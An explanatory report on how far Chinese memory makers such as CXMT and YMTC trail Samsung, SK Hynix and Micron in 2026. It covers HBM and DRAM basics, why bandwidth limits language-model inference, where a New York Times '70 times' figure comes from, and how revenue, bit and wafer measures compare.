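# The memory chip gap between Chinese producers and Samsung and SK Hynix in 2026

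## What are memory chips, and why do AI chips need them?

Memory chips store the data and programs that computers use. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make more than 90% of the fast kind used as working memory, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China has a smaller memory industry, led by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). The gap between these firms and the Korean ones matters for artificial intelligence because the chips that run AI models need a lot of very fast memory, and US export controls restrict its sale to China.

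Samsung and SK Hynix also run plants in China, and *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) lists these plants among the sources of the country's memory output. Because the plants belong to Korean companies, their output does not count as Chinese in a comparison of the two industries.

### Kinds of memory

Logic chips process data by adding, multiplying and comparing it, while memory chips hold the data and return it on request. A computer needs both, and it usually needs two kinds of memory, one for data in use and one for long-term storage.

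DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), CXMT's main product, does the first job. Micron's *Introduction to Memory*, a training course for new employees, describes the basic cell as one capacitor, which is either charged or uncharged, and one transistor, which acts as a switch. Each cell stores a single bit, a 1 or a 0, and a chip has billions of cells. The charge leaks away quickly, and even reading a cell drains it, so the chip has to keep rewriting its contents. When the power goes off, the data disappear. But DRAM is fast at both reading and writing, so phones, laptops and servers use it to hold the data they are working on.

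NAND flash, YMTC's main product, keeps data when the power is off. It stores the data as charge trapped in a film, which can hold it for up to ten years without power. Flash reads slowly and writes even more slowly, but it stores more bits per dollar. Phones keep photographs in NAND flash, and laptops' solid-state drives use it to store files.

DRAM comes in several forms, which differ mostly in how the memory connects to the processor. The standard form, DDR, sits on modules that plug into the circuit board of a PC or server. LPDDR is a low-power version for phones and laptops. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several DRAM dies (pieces of silicon cut from a larger disc) that sits right beside the processor.

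Bandwidth is the amount of data that a memory can deliver per second, and it is where these products differ most. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give a rough comparison:

| Product | Main use | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | AI chips | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W |
| One DDR5 module | PCs and servers | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W |
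| One LPDDR5 module | Phones and laptops | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W |
| One flash card | Storage | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s (reading) | 50 W |

The HBM stack holds less data than the DDR5 module but delivers 32 times as much per second, because it has 2,048 data wires and the module has 64. Each wire carries 6.4 gigabits per second in both products. An LPDDR module uses only 3 watts, but matching one HBM stack's speed would take 32 LPDDR modules, which would use 96 watts in total, and a chip designer would have to find room for all of them.

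The drawback of HBM is its price. Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, calculate that a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, because taller stacks and denser dies are harder to make. The price of a gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026, when demand exceeded supply.

### What is inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean a single die or the finished device that a customer buys. A finished AI chip is a package containing several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies in the middle do the arithmetic, and HBM stacks sit beside them. Both rest on the interposer, a thin layer, usually of silicon, filled with dense copper wiring.

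The package uses an interposer because an ordinary circuit board cannot carry thousands of connections in so small a space. The short distance between logic and memory also helps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which puts two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package. Nvidia uses two dies because manufacturers cannot make a single one much larger than about 850 square millimetres.

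Different companies make these parts. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic, supplying Nvidia and nearly every other American AI chip designer. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts TSMC's share of leading-edge manufacturing capacity at almost 90%. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips, was 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm. SMIC, the leading Chinese contract manufacturer, had 5%.

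TSMC also joins the pieces together, using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC's *CoWoS* dates the method's volume production to 2012. The HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Downing found in November 2026 that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

A finished AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made. IFP gives the example of packaging, where extra logic dies or HBM yield no more chips if nobody has the capacity to assemble them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the constraint. Epoch AI estimates that by the last quarter of 2025, four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were using about 97% of the world's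 HBM.

### Why bandwidth limits a language model

A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers that it learned in training. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. To produce each token the processor has to read the weights from memory and calculate with them. For the next token it reads them all over again. That gives a simple ceiling for one user on one chip:

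tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Three chips whose bandwidth Epoch AI lists have enough memory to hold a model with 100 GB of weights, but they can run it at different speeds. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes (1,600 GB) per second, so it can read the weights 16 times a second and write at most 16 tokens. The other version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, has 4 TB/s, which allows 40 tokens per second. Nvidia's B300 has 8 TB/s, which allows 80. Based on bandwidth alone, a B300 user can get an answer five times as fast as a 950PR user.

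Writing a token takes only about two arithmetic operations for each byte of weights, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). At 4 TB/s, the 950DT therefore performs about 8 trillion operations a second for its single user. Its rated peak for eight-bit numbers is about 1,000 trillion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle, waiting for data. *SPAD* (2025), a chip design study, simulated an Nvidia H100 with half of its processing cores removed and found that the time to write each token rose by only 22%.

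A model also stores intermediate results for the text so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads them at every step, so the formula has to count the cache as well as the weights. With a 20 GB cache, the ceiling on the 950PR drops from 16 tokens per second to about 13. In long conversations the cache can outgrow the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

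The ceiling applies to each user, not to the chip as a whole. Operators group requests into batches so that each reading of the weights serves many users. With ten users at once, the 950DT in the example could write up to 400 tokens per second in total, but no more than 40 for each user. Batching helps less with the cache, because each user has a separate one that takes up memory and that the chip must read for that user alone.

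Many current models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. For these models, the 100 GB in the example represents only the weights that one token uses. The memory still has to hold the rest, so these models need more capacity for the same speed. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across several. This combines the bandwidth of all the chips, but communication between them takes time.

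Chips also don't reach their rated bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports timings of small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights and one user, on four Nvidia chips. The L4 achieved 81% of its rated bandwidth and the H100 only 27%. The H100 is rated at 11 times the bandwidth of the L4, but it delivered a little under 4 times as much in these tests. The fivefold gap between the 950PR and the B300 is also a gap in rated bandwidth, so it may be narrower in practice for small models on lightly loaded chips. Software could widen the gap, as Epoch AI expects Nvidia's more mature programs to get more out of the hardware than Huawei's do.

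### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Everything so far concerns decode, the phase in which a model writes its answer. Decode follows prefill, the phase in which the model reads the user's prompt. Both phases use the same weights, but they put the heaviest load on different parts of the chip.

In prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel. The chip uses each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt. With a 2,000-token prompt, it performs about 4,000 operations per byte of weights read, compared with two during decode for one user.

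In what engineers call the roofline model, a chip's performance cannot exceed either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations it performs per byte. For the 950DT, these two limits are equal at 250 operations per byte (1,000 trillion operations per second divided by 4 trillion bytes per second). Decode for one user performs far fewer operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Prefill of a long prompt performs far more, so the logic die limits its speed.

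Slower memory is therefore much less of a handicap in prefill. Huawei designed the 950PR for this phase, and Epoch AI infers that the chip's memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. The 950DT has HBM, so it suits decode. Training a model is like prefill in that the chip works on many tokens at once.

The imbalance in decode has been growing for years. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. More recently, reasoning models have made the imbalance worse by generating long sequences of tokens before they answer. The user may never see these tokens, but each one requires another read from memory.

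### What memory costs

Memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share spent on logic dies stayed at 13–14%, and the share spent on packaging fell from 19% to 15%.

Chip designers do not publish what they spend on parts, so Epoch AI estimated it. It first estimated how many chips of each type Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had produced in each quarter, largely from company revenue, with corrections for unsold stock and the weeks between assembly and sale. It then multiplied those volumes by the cost of each chip's parts. It calculated the memory cost by multiplying the gigabytes of HBM on each chip by analysts' estimates of the price per gigabyte, with an allowance for memory lost when packages fail in assembly.

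HBM prices are the least certain part of this estimate because suppliers negotiate them privately. If only those prices are uncertain, HBM's share of component spending lies between 48% and 56% at the start of the period and between 60% and 67% at the end. If the estimates for every component are off at once, in the least favorable direction, the ranges widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. The rise still looks well supported, because an error in HBM prices would probably affect both ends of the period, and memory per chip certainly increased, from 141 GB in Nvidia's H200 to 288 GB in the B300. Spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while total component spending rose from $22 billion to $52 billion.

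These are shares of the cost of a chip's parts, which is far less than the chip's price. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200 cost $3,480, while Chinese buyers were reportedly offered the same chip at about $27,000, according to IFP. A maker of AI chips with margins like that can afford expensive memory, but getting enough of it is harder. The estimate also excludes Huawei and other Chinese designers, whose costs may be quite different.

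### How to measure memory production

Claims about who leads in memory, and by how much, rest on several different measures, and the choice can change the answer.

Revenue is the easiest measure to find, because listed companies report it. But it rises and falls with prices, so a producer's revenue can soar in a shortage even if its factories make no more chips. It also gives extra weight to companies that sell HBM, which costs more per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM.

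Bit shipments measure the amount of memory sold, whatever its price. They reflect physical output more closely, but they count a gigabyte in a cheap phone the same as a gigabyte beside an AI processor.

Factory capacity is measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a factory begins to process each month. Memory makers build their chips on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, each of which holds hundreds of dies. For scale, TSMC's 3-nanometre logic lines should reach 140,000 to 200,000 wafer starts per month by the end of 2026, according to IFP.

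How much memory a factory produces depends on how many wafers it starts, the density of the dies, and the yield, which is the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory starts 100,000 wafers a month, with 800 dies on each wafer and 2 GB on each die. It produces 128 million GB a month at a yield of 80%, but only 80 million GB at 50%. A rival with a finer process could fit more bits on each wafer and widen its lead without adding capacity. HBM also has a second yield, the share of stacks that work, because a stack can fail even when its dies were good.

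CXMT's share of the world's DRAM depends on how it is measured. KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* cites an estimate by the research firm Yole Group that the company had about 11.1% of capacity. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) puts its market share at 8% in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) attributes about 95% of DRAM production to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which would leave only about 5% for all other producers, including CXMT. The three figures must use different measures or dates.

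For HBM there is also the generation to consider. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, publishes a new version of the HBM standard every few years, and an intermediate step such as HBM3E can arrive in between. Ma and Patterson list the maximum for each:

| Generation | Year introduced | Bandwidth per stack | Dies per stack | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB |
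| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 64 GB |

Up to HBM3E, bandwidth grew because each wire carried data faster. HBM4 doubled the width of the connection to 2,048 bits, according to JEDEC's announcement of the standard. A full stack of HBM2E and a full stack of HBM3 both hold 24 GB, so they would count equally in any total measured in bits. But the HBM3 stack delivers 78% more data per second, which directly increases how fast a model produces its answer during decode.

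## What did the New York Times report, and what does "70 times" measure?

In February 2026 the New York Times reported a gap of 70 to 1 without specifying the kind of memory. The figure appeared in Meaghan Tobin's article *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (2026), which described an industry with plenty of money and momentum that still makes fewer and slower chips than its foreign competitors. Huawei, which leads the effort, has said it needs almost two more years to match the chips Nvidia sells now.

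According to Tobin, China's government has spent more than $150 billion on its drive to make advanced chips at home, which began more than a decade ago. Tobin also reports that Chinese companies will most likely make just 2% as many AI chips in 2026 as foreign firms, and that companies outside China will make 70 times as much "memory storage capacity" as Chinese chip makers. Both figures come from Tim Fist, a director at IFP, and Tobin gives no calculation for either.

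### The money and the AI chips

The $150 billion went to the chip industry as a whole. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives the same figure as an estimate of public funding since the mid-2010s for chipmakers and suppliers of equipment and materials. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, says the true total may be far higher. The figure does not separate memory from other chips, so it does not show how much the state has spent on CXMT and YMTC.

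Fist's 2% closely matches an earlier estimate that Fist helped produce at IFP. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) projected that Huawei's 2026 output would equal 1–2% of the output of American chip designers, wherever their chips were manufactured. It projected between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei and 6.89 million for the American designers. B300-equivalents weight each chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's B300.

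The Times wrote "as many A.I. chips", but the IFP estimate compares computing power, and Huawei's chips are weaker. Adamson and colleagues treat 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips as equal in computing power to 55,000 B300s, or five 910Cs to one B300. If every American chip were a B300 and every Huawei chip a 910C, Huawei would make between 4.5% and 12% as many chips as the Americans but supply only 1–2% as much computing power.

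CFR, another think tank, reached a similar result with a different method. Its *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026, which CFR considers very aggressive, and still estimates Huawei's total computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia accounts for about 63% of American output in the IFP projection, so 4% of Nvidia's total is about 2.5% of the American total.

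### Could the figure cover all memory?

"Memory storage capacity" is harder to interpret because capacity can mean a factory's wafer starts or the number of bits the finished memory holds. The word "storage" suggests bits, but World Trade Scanner's *US Restrictions on China Inhibit Advanced Chip Production*, which reprints the article, shortens the phrase to "memory capacity" in its summary.

Neither wording mentions HBM, so a reader would naturally take the figure to cover every kind of memory. A simple formula tests that reading:

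output elsewhere ÷ Chinese output = (1 − Chinese share) ÷ Chinese share

A ratio of 70 would require China's share to be 1.4%, and CXMT alone has a far larger share of DRAM. The 8% market share that Yicai reported gives a ratio of 11.5, and Yole Group's estimate of 11.1% of capacity gives 8. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that CXMT would start 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15% of world DRAM production. On that forecast, the rest of the world makes a little under six times as much as CXMT.

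CXMT may well get fewer bits from each wafer than its rivals do, which would make its share of the world's bits smaller than its share of wafers. But this cannot explain the gap between 15% of the wafers and 1.4% of the bits, because its rivals would have to get about 12 times as many bits from each wafer. Patel and colleagues judged CXMT's DDR5 to be only a couple of years behind that of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which is much too short a lag for a twelvefold difference.

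The broad reading also fails if NAND flash is included. CXMT's share of DRAM is far above 1.4%, so a combined Chinese share of 1.4% would require YMTC's share of flash to be below 1.4%.

### Fist's calculation

The number does fit HBM, and the IFP report of October 2025 contains the sum. Adamson and colleagues took the world total from TrendForce, a market research firm that expected makers to ship 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026. For China they used SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT would make 2.2 million HBM stacks. They assumed that each would be an HBM3 stack of 12 dies, holding 24 GB. The rest is arithmetic:

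2.2 million stacks × 24 GB × 8 bits per byte = 0.42 billion gigabits

(30 − 0.42) ÷ 0.42 = 70

In gigabytes, that is about 3.75 billion for the whole world and 53 million for China.

Tobin did not cite the report, so the link between the two is an inference, though a strong one. Fist is one of the report's four authors, the ratio is for the same year, and the estimate for AI chips appears in the same pages. "Storage capacity" is also a fair description of a total in gigabits.

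The newspaper accurately refers to "companies outside China." IFP's report instead describes the 70-fold gap as an American lead over China, even though the total includes everything that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. The newspaper article does not mention that the comparison covers only HBM.

That omission also affects its statement that the production gap is especially big for memory chips. An output of 2% means a ratio of 50 to 1 for AI chips, and the ratio for HBM is somewhat larger, at 70 to 1. For DRAM as a whole, the shares above give ratios between about 6 and 12, so China is much closer to its competitors there than in AI chips.

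The "70 times" figure also covers only the memory that Chinese companies make, not what they have imported. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, most of them from Samsung before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. That is about six times the number they expected CXMT to make in 2026.

A similar figure from Epoch AI, a 73-fold gap in usable HBM in 2026, compares Nvidia with Huawei, so it is not evidence for or against the "70 times" figure.

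### Early estimates of Chinese output

The Chinese figure is the weakest part of Fist's calculation. World output comes from three large companies that have sold HBM for years, while CXMT had hardly begun. IFP's figures put CXMT's output at 40,000 stacks in 2025 and 55 times as many in 2026. A forecast of such a steep rise can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would change the ratio by nearly the same factor.

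Patel and colleagues put the 2026 figure at about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips. At eight stacks per chip, that many chips would need 2.0 to 2.4 million stacks, which gives a ratio between 64 and 77.

They calculated that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity, so they did not think a lack of wafers held CXMT back. But CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and they expected that converting the lines and improving yields would take time. They called their forecast somewhat conservative and thought CXMT would probably be able to make the faster HBM3E in 2026.

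Five months later, Grunewald and Akula (2026) gave a much higher estimate in *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Their best guess was that CXMT and other Chinese manufacturers would produce about 7 million "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3. They estimated this would be enough for about 600,000 AI chips, assuming each chip uses eight HBM stacks and 70% of the packaged chips work.

Those numbers make sense only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million stacks, at eight per chip, are enough for 875,000 chips. If 70% of those work, that leaves 612,500, close to the 600,000 in the article. Seven million single dies would make only 583,000 stacks of 12, enough for 73,000 chips, of which about 51,000 would work. The AI Frontiers article is inconsistent about units elsewhere too, calling Samsung's 7 million stockpiled stacks "HBM chips" near the beginning and counting them as stacks later.

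The ratio depends heavily on the unit used. The table keeps TrendForce's 30 billion gigabits as the world total and changes only the Chinese output.

| Chinese HBM output in 2026 | Billion gigabits | Output elsewhere ÷ Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million stacks of 24 GB (Grunewald and Akula, if "dies" means stacks) | 1.34 | 21 |
| 2.2 million stacks of 24 GB (Adamson and colleagues) | 0.42 | 70 |
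| 2.2 million stacks of 16 GB (eight dies each instead of 12) | 0.28 | 106 |
| 7 million single dies of 2 GB | 0.11 | 267 |
| 500,000 stacks of 24 GB (a slow start, for illustration) | 0.10 | about 310 |

The two forecasts therefore imply ratios of 70 and 21. They may differ partly because IFP treats CXMT as the whole Chinese industry, while Grunewald and Akula include other producers. However, Grunewald and Akula do not show how they arrived at 7 million, and they describe their estimates as highly uncertain.

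Events in 2026 support the lower forecast of Chinese output, or perhaps an even lower one. CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of the year, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that it had not yet placed any orders for mass production. Downing's finding in November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume also supports a low estimate. If CXMT finished the year with half a million stacks, the ratio for 2026 would be above 300, and Fist's figure would have understated the gap.

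The world total could also be wrong. TrendForce's forecasts imply that it will grow 27%, from 23.7 billion gigabits in 2025 to 30 billion in 2026. Every additional billion gigabits from the established producers would raise Fist's ratio by a little over 2, which is a small effect compared with the uncertainty about China.

All three groups of analysts want tighter controls on China's access to HBM or to the equipment for making it. They could use a low estimate of Chinese output to argue that controls work, or a high one to argue that controls have gaps, so their shared policy view does not bias the estimates in one direction.

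### Why other measures give other gaps

Even if Chinese output is fixed at 2.2 million stacks, the gap depends on whether one counts stacks, bits or bandwidth. Each HBM stack in Nvidia's B300 holds 36 GB and delivers 1 TB/s. If all HBM made outside China in 2026 were of this kind, it would come to about 103 million stacks, or 47 times the Chinese number. The ratio in bits is higher, at 70, because each foreign stack holds 50% more than a Chinese one. The ratio in total bandwidth would be about 57, lower than the ratio in bits, because a 24 GB stack of HBM3 can deliver up to 819 GB/s, which is more per gigabyte than the B300's memory.

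That last result is less reassuring for Huawei than it looks, because a chip package has room for only a few memory stacks. Slower stacks therefore make the chip slower, however many the factory can supply.

Counting wafers gives a different ratio. Grunewald and Akula estimate that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production. Even if Chinese companies produced all of the remaining 3%, the three leaders would process 32 times as many wafers. The gap in usable memory would be wider if Chinese factories lost a larger share of their dies and stacks to defects than the leaders did.

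The gap in revenue across all DRAM is much smaller. CXMT earns its money from ordinary DRAM, so it can hold 8% of the DRAM market while making barely 1% of the world's HBM.

Measuring China's lag in years does not account for production volume. The usual method is to take a product the follower makes and find when the leaders first made an equivalent. When Grunewald and Akula wrote in February 2026, CXMT was producing HBM of a generation that Korean companies first made in 2016, which suggests a lag of ten years. They put HBM3, which CXMT was still developing, only three to four years behind.

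A ratio of output can also change much faster than a lag in years. By IFP's figures, the rest of the world made 3,090 times as much HBM as China in 2025 and would make 70 times as much in 2026. A producer that starts from almost nothing can multiply its output many times over by opening its first production line, even if its technology is as far behind as before. Such a fall in the ratio therefore would not mean that China had done most of its catching up in a year.

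## How far behind are Chinese producers in ordinary memory?

In ordinary memory, the gap is far smaller than 70 to 1. CXMT took about 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so producers elsewhere earned about ten times as much. In NAND flash, YMTC shipped between 14% and 16.5% of the world's bits in the second quarter, so producers elsewhere shipped five to six times as many. These ratios depend on the measure used, and revenue was an especially poor guide to output in 2026 because prices rose so much.

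### DRAM revenue in 2026

TrendForce ranks DRAM suppliers by revenue every quarter. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* reproduces the ranking for the first two quarters of 2026, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives the main results for the third. The second article has no figure for CXMT, so the table's third-quarter figure for CXMT comes from the company's own accounts.

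| Supplier | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $37.3 billion (38.5%) | $61.0 billion (39.4%) | $72.8 billion (37.8%) |
| SK Hynix | $28.0 billion (28.8%) | $38.6 billion (24.9%) | $55.3 billion (28.7%) |
| Micron | $21.8 billion (22.4%) | $36.0 billion (23.3%) | $39.8 billion (20.6%) |
| CXMT | $7.3 billion (7.6%) | $14.6 billion (9.5%) | $17.8 billion (9.2%) |
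| World | $97.0 billion | $154.7 billion | $192.6 billion |

CXMT reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan. Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, converts this to $17.8 billion, and dividing by TrendForce's market total gives the share:

17.8 ÷ 192.6 = 9.2%

Two other figures support this result. Counterpoint Research put CXMT at 9% of a market of about $200 billion, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Subtracting the revenue of every supplier with a published TrendForce figure from the $192.6 billion leaves $18.8 billion for CXMT and a few tiny producers. Those tiny producers together earned only $0.8 billion in the second quarter.

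CXMT's revenue doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew 22%, slightly less than the market. Its share fell from 10% to 9% in Counterpoint's rounded figures, but the actual loss was probably only a few tenths of a point. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to come under more pressure as its rivals ship more HBM4, which sells at higher prices.

### The memory shortage

The shortage began with AI data centers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron prioritized HBM because their richest customers wanted it, which left less capacity for the DRAM in phones, laptops and cars. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centers will consume 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

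AI servers also need ordinary DRAM, and more of it as AI models begin to work as agents. Agents run programs and call other software, which a server does on its general-purpose processors (CPUs) rather than its AI chips. *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, cites Counterpoint figures showing that cloud operators now install one CPU for every two AI chips, up from one for every four. Counterpoint also reports that each CPU socket in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks comes with 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

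Supply could not keep up, because a new factory takes years to build and Counterpoint expects most of the big ones to open only in 2028. Buyers therefore competed for a nearly fixed amount of memory. The world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments in bits grew by only about 4%. Together these numbers imply that the average price of a bit rose about four and a half times:

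4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5

The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. Counterpoint's 4% could mean growth since the previous quarter rather than over the year, which would make the yearly price increase somewhat different. But reading it as yearly growth fits trade data from the spring. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) found that the value of world memory exports hit a record in April, while the volume was about the same as a year earlier.

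Rising memory prices have hurt makers of consumer electronics most. DRAM accounts for up to 30% of the input costs of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS. At the start of the year, Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15–20%. Some buyers have switched to modules with less memory. TrendForce expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter. The increases are slowing, partly because long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the memory customers buy, and partly because PC and phone makers can't afford to pay much more.

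### What the shortage did for CXMT

When the three leaders moved capacity to servers and HBM, they left room in phone memory, where CXMT was already strong, Yicai reported, citing TrendForce's analysis. Prices also moved in favor of CXMT, which sells almost nothing except DDR and LPDDR. In the year to the third quarter, DDR revenue grew sixfold and LPDDR revenue nearly fivefold, while HBM revenue nearly doubled.

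CXMT's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 269 billion yuan, more than eight times the figure for the same months of 2025. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 89.5% in the third quarter. In 2023 the margin was −113%, meaning that the chips cost more than twice as much to make as customers paid for them. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, according to *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (백 and 안, 2026), a study by the Korean broker Hana Securities.

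CXMT reported a third-quarter net profit of 54.4 billion yuan for its shareholders, but this figure is harder to interpret because outside investors, many of them state funds, own most of the economic interest in some of its factories. CXMT controls these factories through voting agreements and includes all of their revenue in its accounts. In 2025, 74% of the group's net profit went to the outside investors.

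### Why revenue is a poor measure of output

SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 28.8% to 24.9% in the second quarter and returned to 28.7% in the third. Pricing caused the swing, since no company loses and regains that much factory capacity in six months. HBM made up a larger part of SK Hynix's shipments than of its rivals', and HBM prices were rising more slowly than ordinary DRAM prices. In the third quarter SK Hynix sharply raised prices for cloud customers and recovered its share.

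Small producers of older memory increased their revenue even faster than CXMT. Nanya of Taiwan, which benefited as the leading producers moved away from DDR3 and DDR4, increased its revenue by 68% in the second quarter and another 60% in the third. Fast revenue growth in 2026 was therefore not evidence of technical progress.

CXMT's costs give a better idea of how much its production grew. Its gross margin in the third quarter was 89.5%, so the chips it sold cost about 12.4 billion yuan to make, 36% more than the 2025 quarterly average of 9.1 billion. Revenue rose to 7.7 times its 2025 average. Output must have grown by more than 36%, because CXMT was also making each bit more cheaply, but it cannot have grown nearly as fast as revenue.

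The same distortion affects measures of CXMT's progress against its rivals. Its share of revenue nearly doubled in a year, from 5% to 9%. But Morningstar's *An analysis of CXMT's prospects ahead of its IPO* gives it 9% of the world's DRAM bits for 2025, and Counterpoint Research put it at roughly 9% of bits in the summer of 2026. These estimates are too coarse to rule out a gain of about a point, but they suggest that much of the rise in CXMT's revenue share came from the price of ordinary DRAM catching up with the price of HBM.

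### Bits and wafers

CXMT's 9% share of the world's DRAM bits is more than all producers together ship as HBM. At $1.90 per gigabit, a $200 billion quarterly market comes to about 105 billion gigabits, and CXMT's share would be about 9.5 billion. TrendForce's forecast for the world's HBM in 2026 works out to only 7.5 billion gigabits per quarter. CXMT's difficulty lies in turning ordinary DRAM into HBM.

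Samsung shipped an estimated 4.7 times as many bits of DRAM as CXMT in the first quarter. Samsung's DRAM revenue was 5.1 times CXMT's, and 백 and 안 put CXMT's average price 5–10% below those of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. If those three charged similar prices, the shares of bits shipped were about 38% for Samsung, 29% for SK Hynix and 8% for CXMT.

The gap in wafer capacity is smaller. SemiAnalysis estimates, cited by 백 and 안, put CXMT at about 265,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 and 350,000 at the end of 2026. The first number is higher than the 257,000 that Patel and colleagues had forecast for 2026. According to *中 CXMT 점유율 10% 추격…삼성·SK, 수십조 증설 서두른다* (권, 2026), CXMT's three working factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, which fits a total of about 300,000 in August. For the end of 2026, SemiAnalysis expects 720,000 a month at Samsung, 595,000 at SK Hynix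 and 385,000 at Micron. CXMT would then have 17% of the four companies' capacity, almost as much as Micron.

Subtracting the capacity that each company planned to add during 2026 gives its position at the start of the year, which is the right comparison for first-quarter sales:

| Measure, early 2026 | Samsung ÷ CXMT | SK Hynix ÷ CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM revenue | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Bits shipped (estimate) | 4.7 | 3.5 |
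| Wafer capacity | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Samsung and SK Hynix each get roughly 1.75 times as many bits per wafer as CXMT, though this is a rough estimate. CXMT was expanding quickly, and some of its newest capacity had not yet produced anything to sell, which makes it look less efficient than it is. But the Korean firms use some of their wafers for HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer, so their advantage in ordinary DRAM may be larger than 1.75 times.

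### DRAM products and processes

CXMT now sells the same types of DRAM as its rivals. It began mass production of LPDDR5 in 2023, DDR5 in 2024 and LPDDR5X, a faster version of LPDDR5, in 2025. Overclock3D's *DDR5 saviour?* reports that CXMT has shown DDR5 running at 8,000 megabits per second on each data wire and LPDDR5X at 10,667. With 64 wires, those speeds give 64 GB/s and 85 GB/s, compared with 51 GB/s for a typical module of either kind.

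In September, China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reported that a flagship phone was using CXMT's LPDDR6, one of the first commercial uses anywhere of the standard that follows LPDDR5X. China Daily is a state newspaper, and one phone model doesn't show that CXMT is making LPDDR6 in large volumes. But CXMT seems to have brought a new standard to market at about the same time as the leaders, which it did not do with DDR5.

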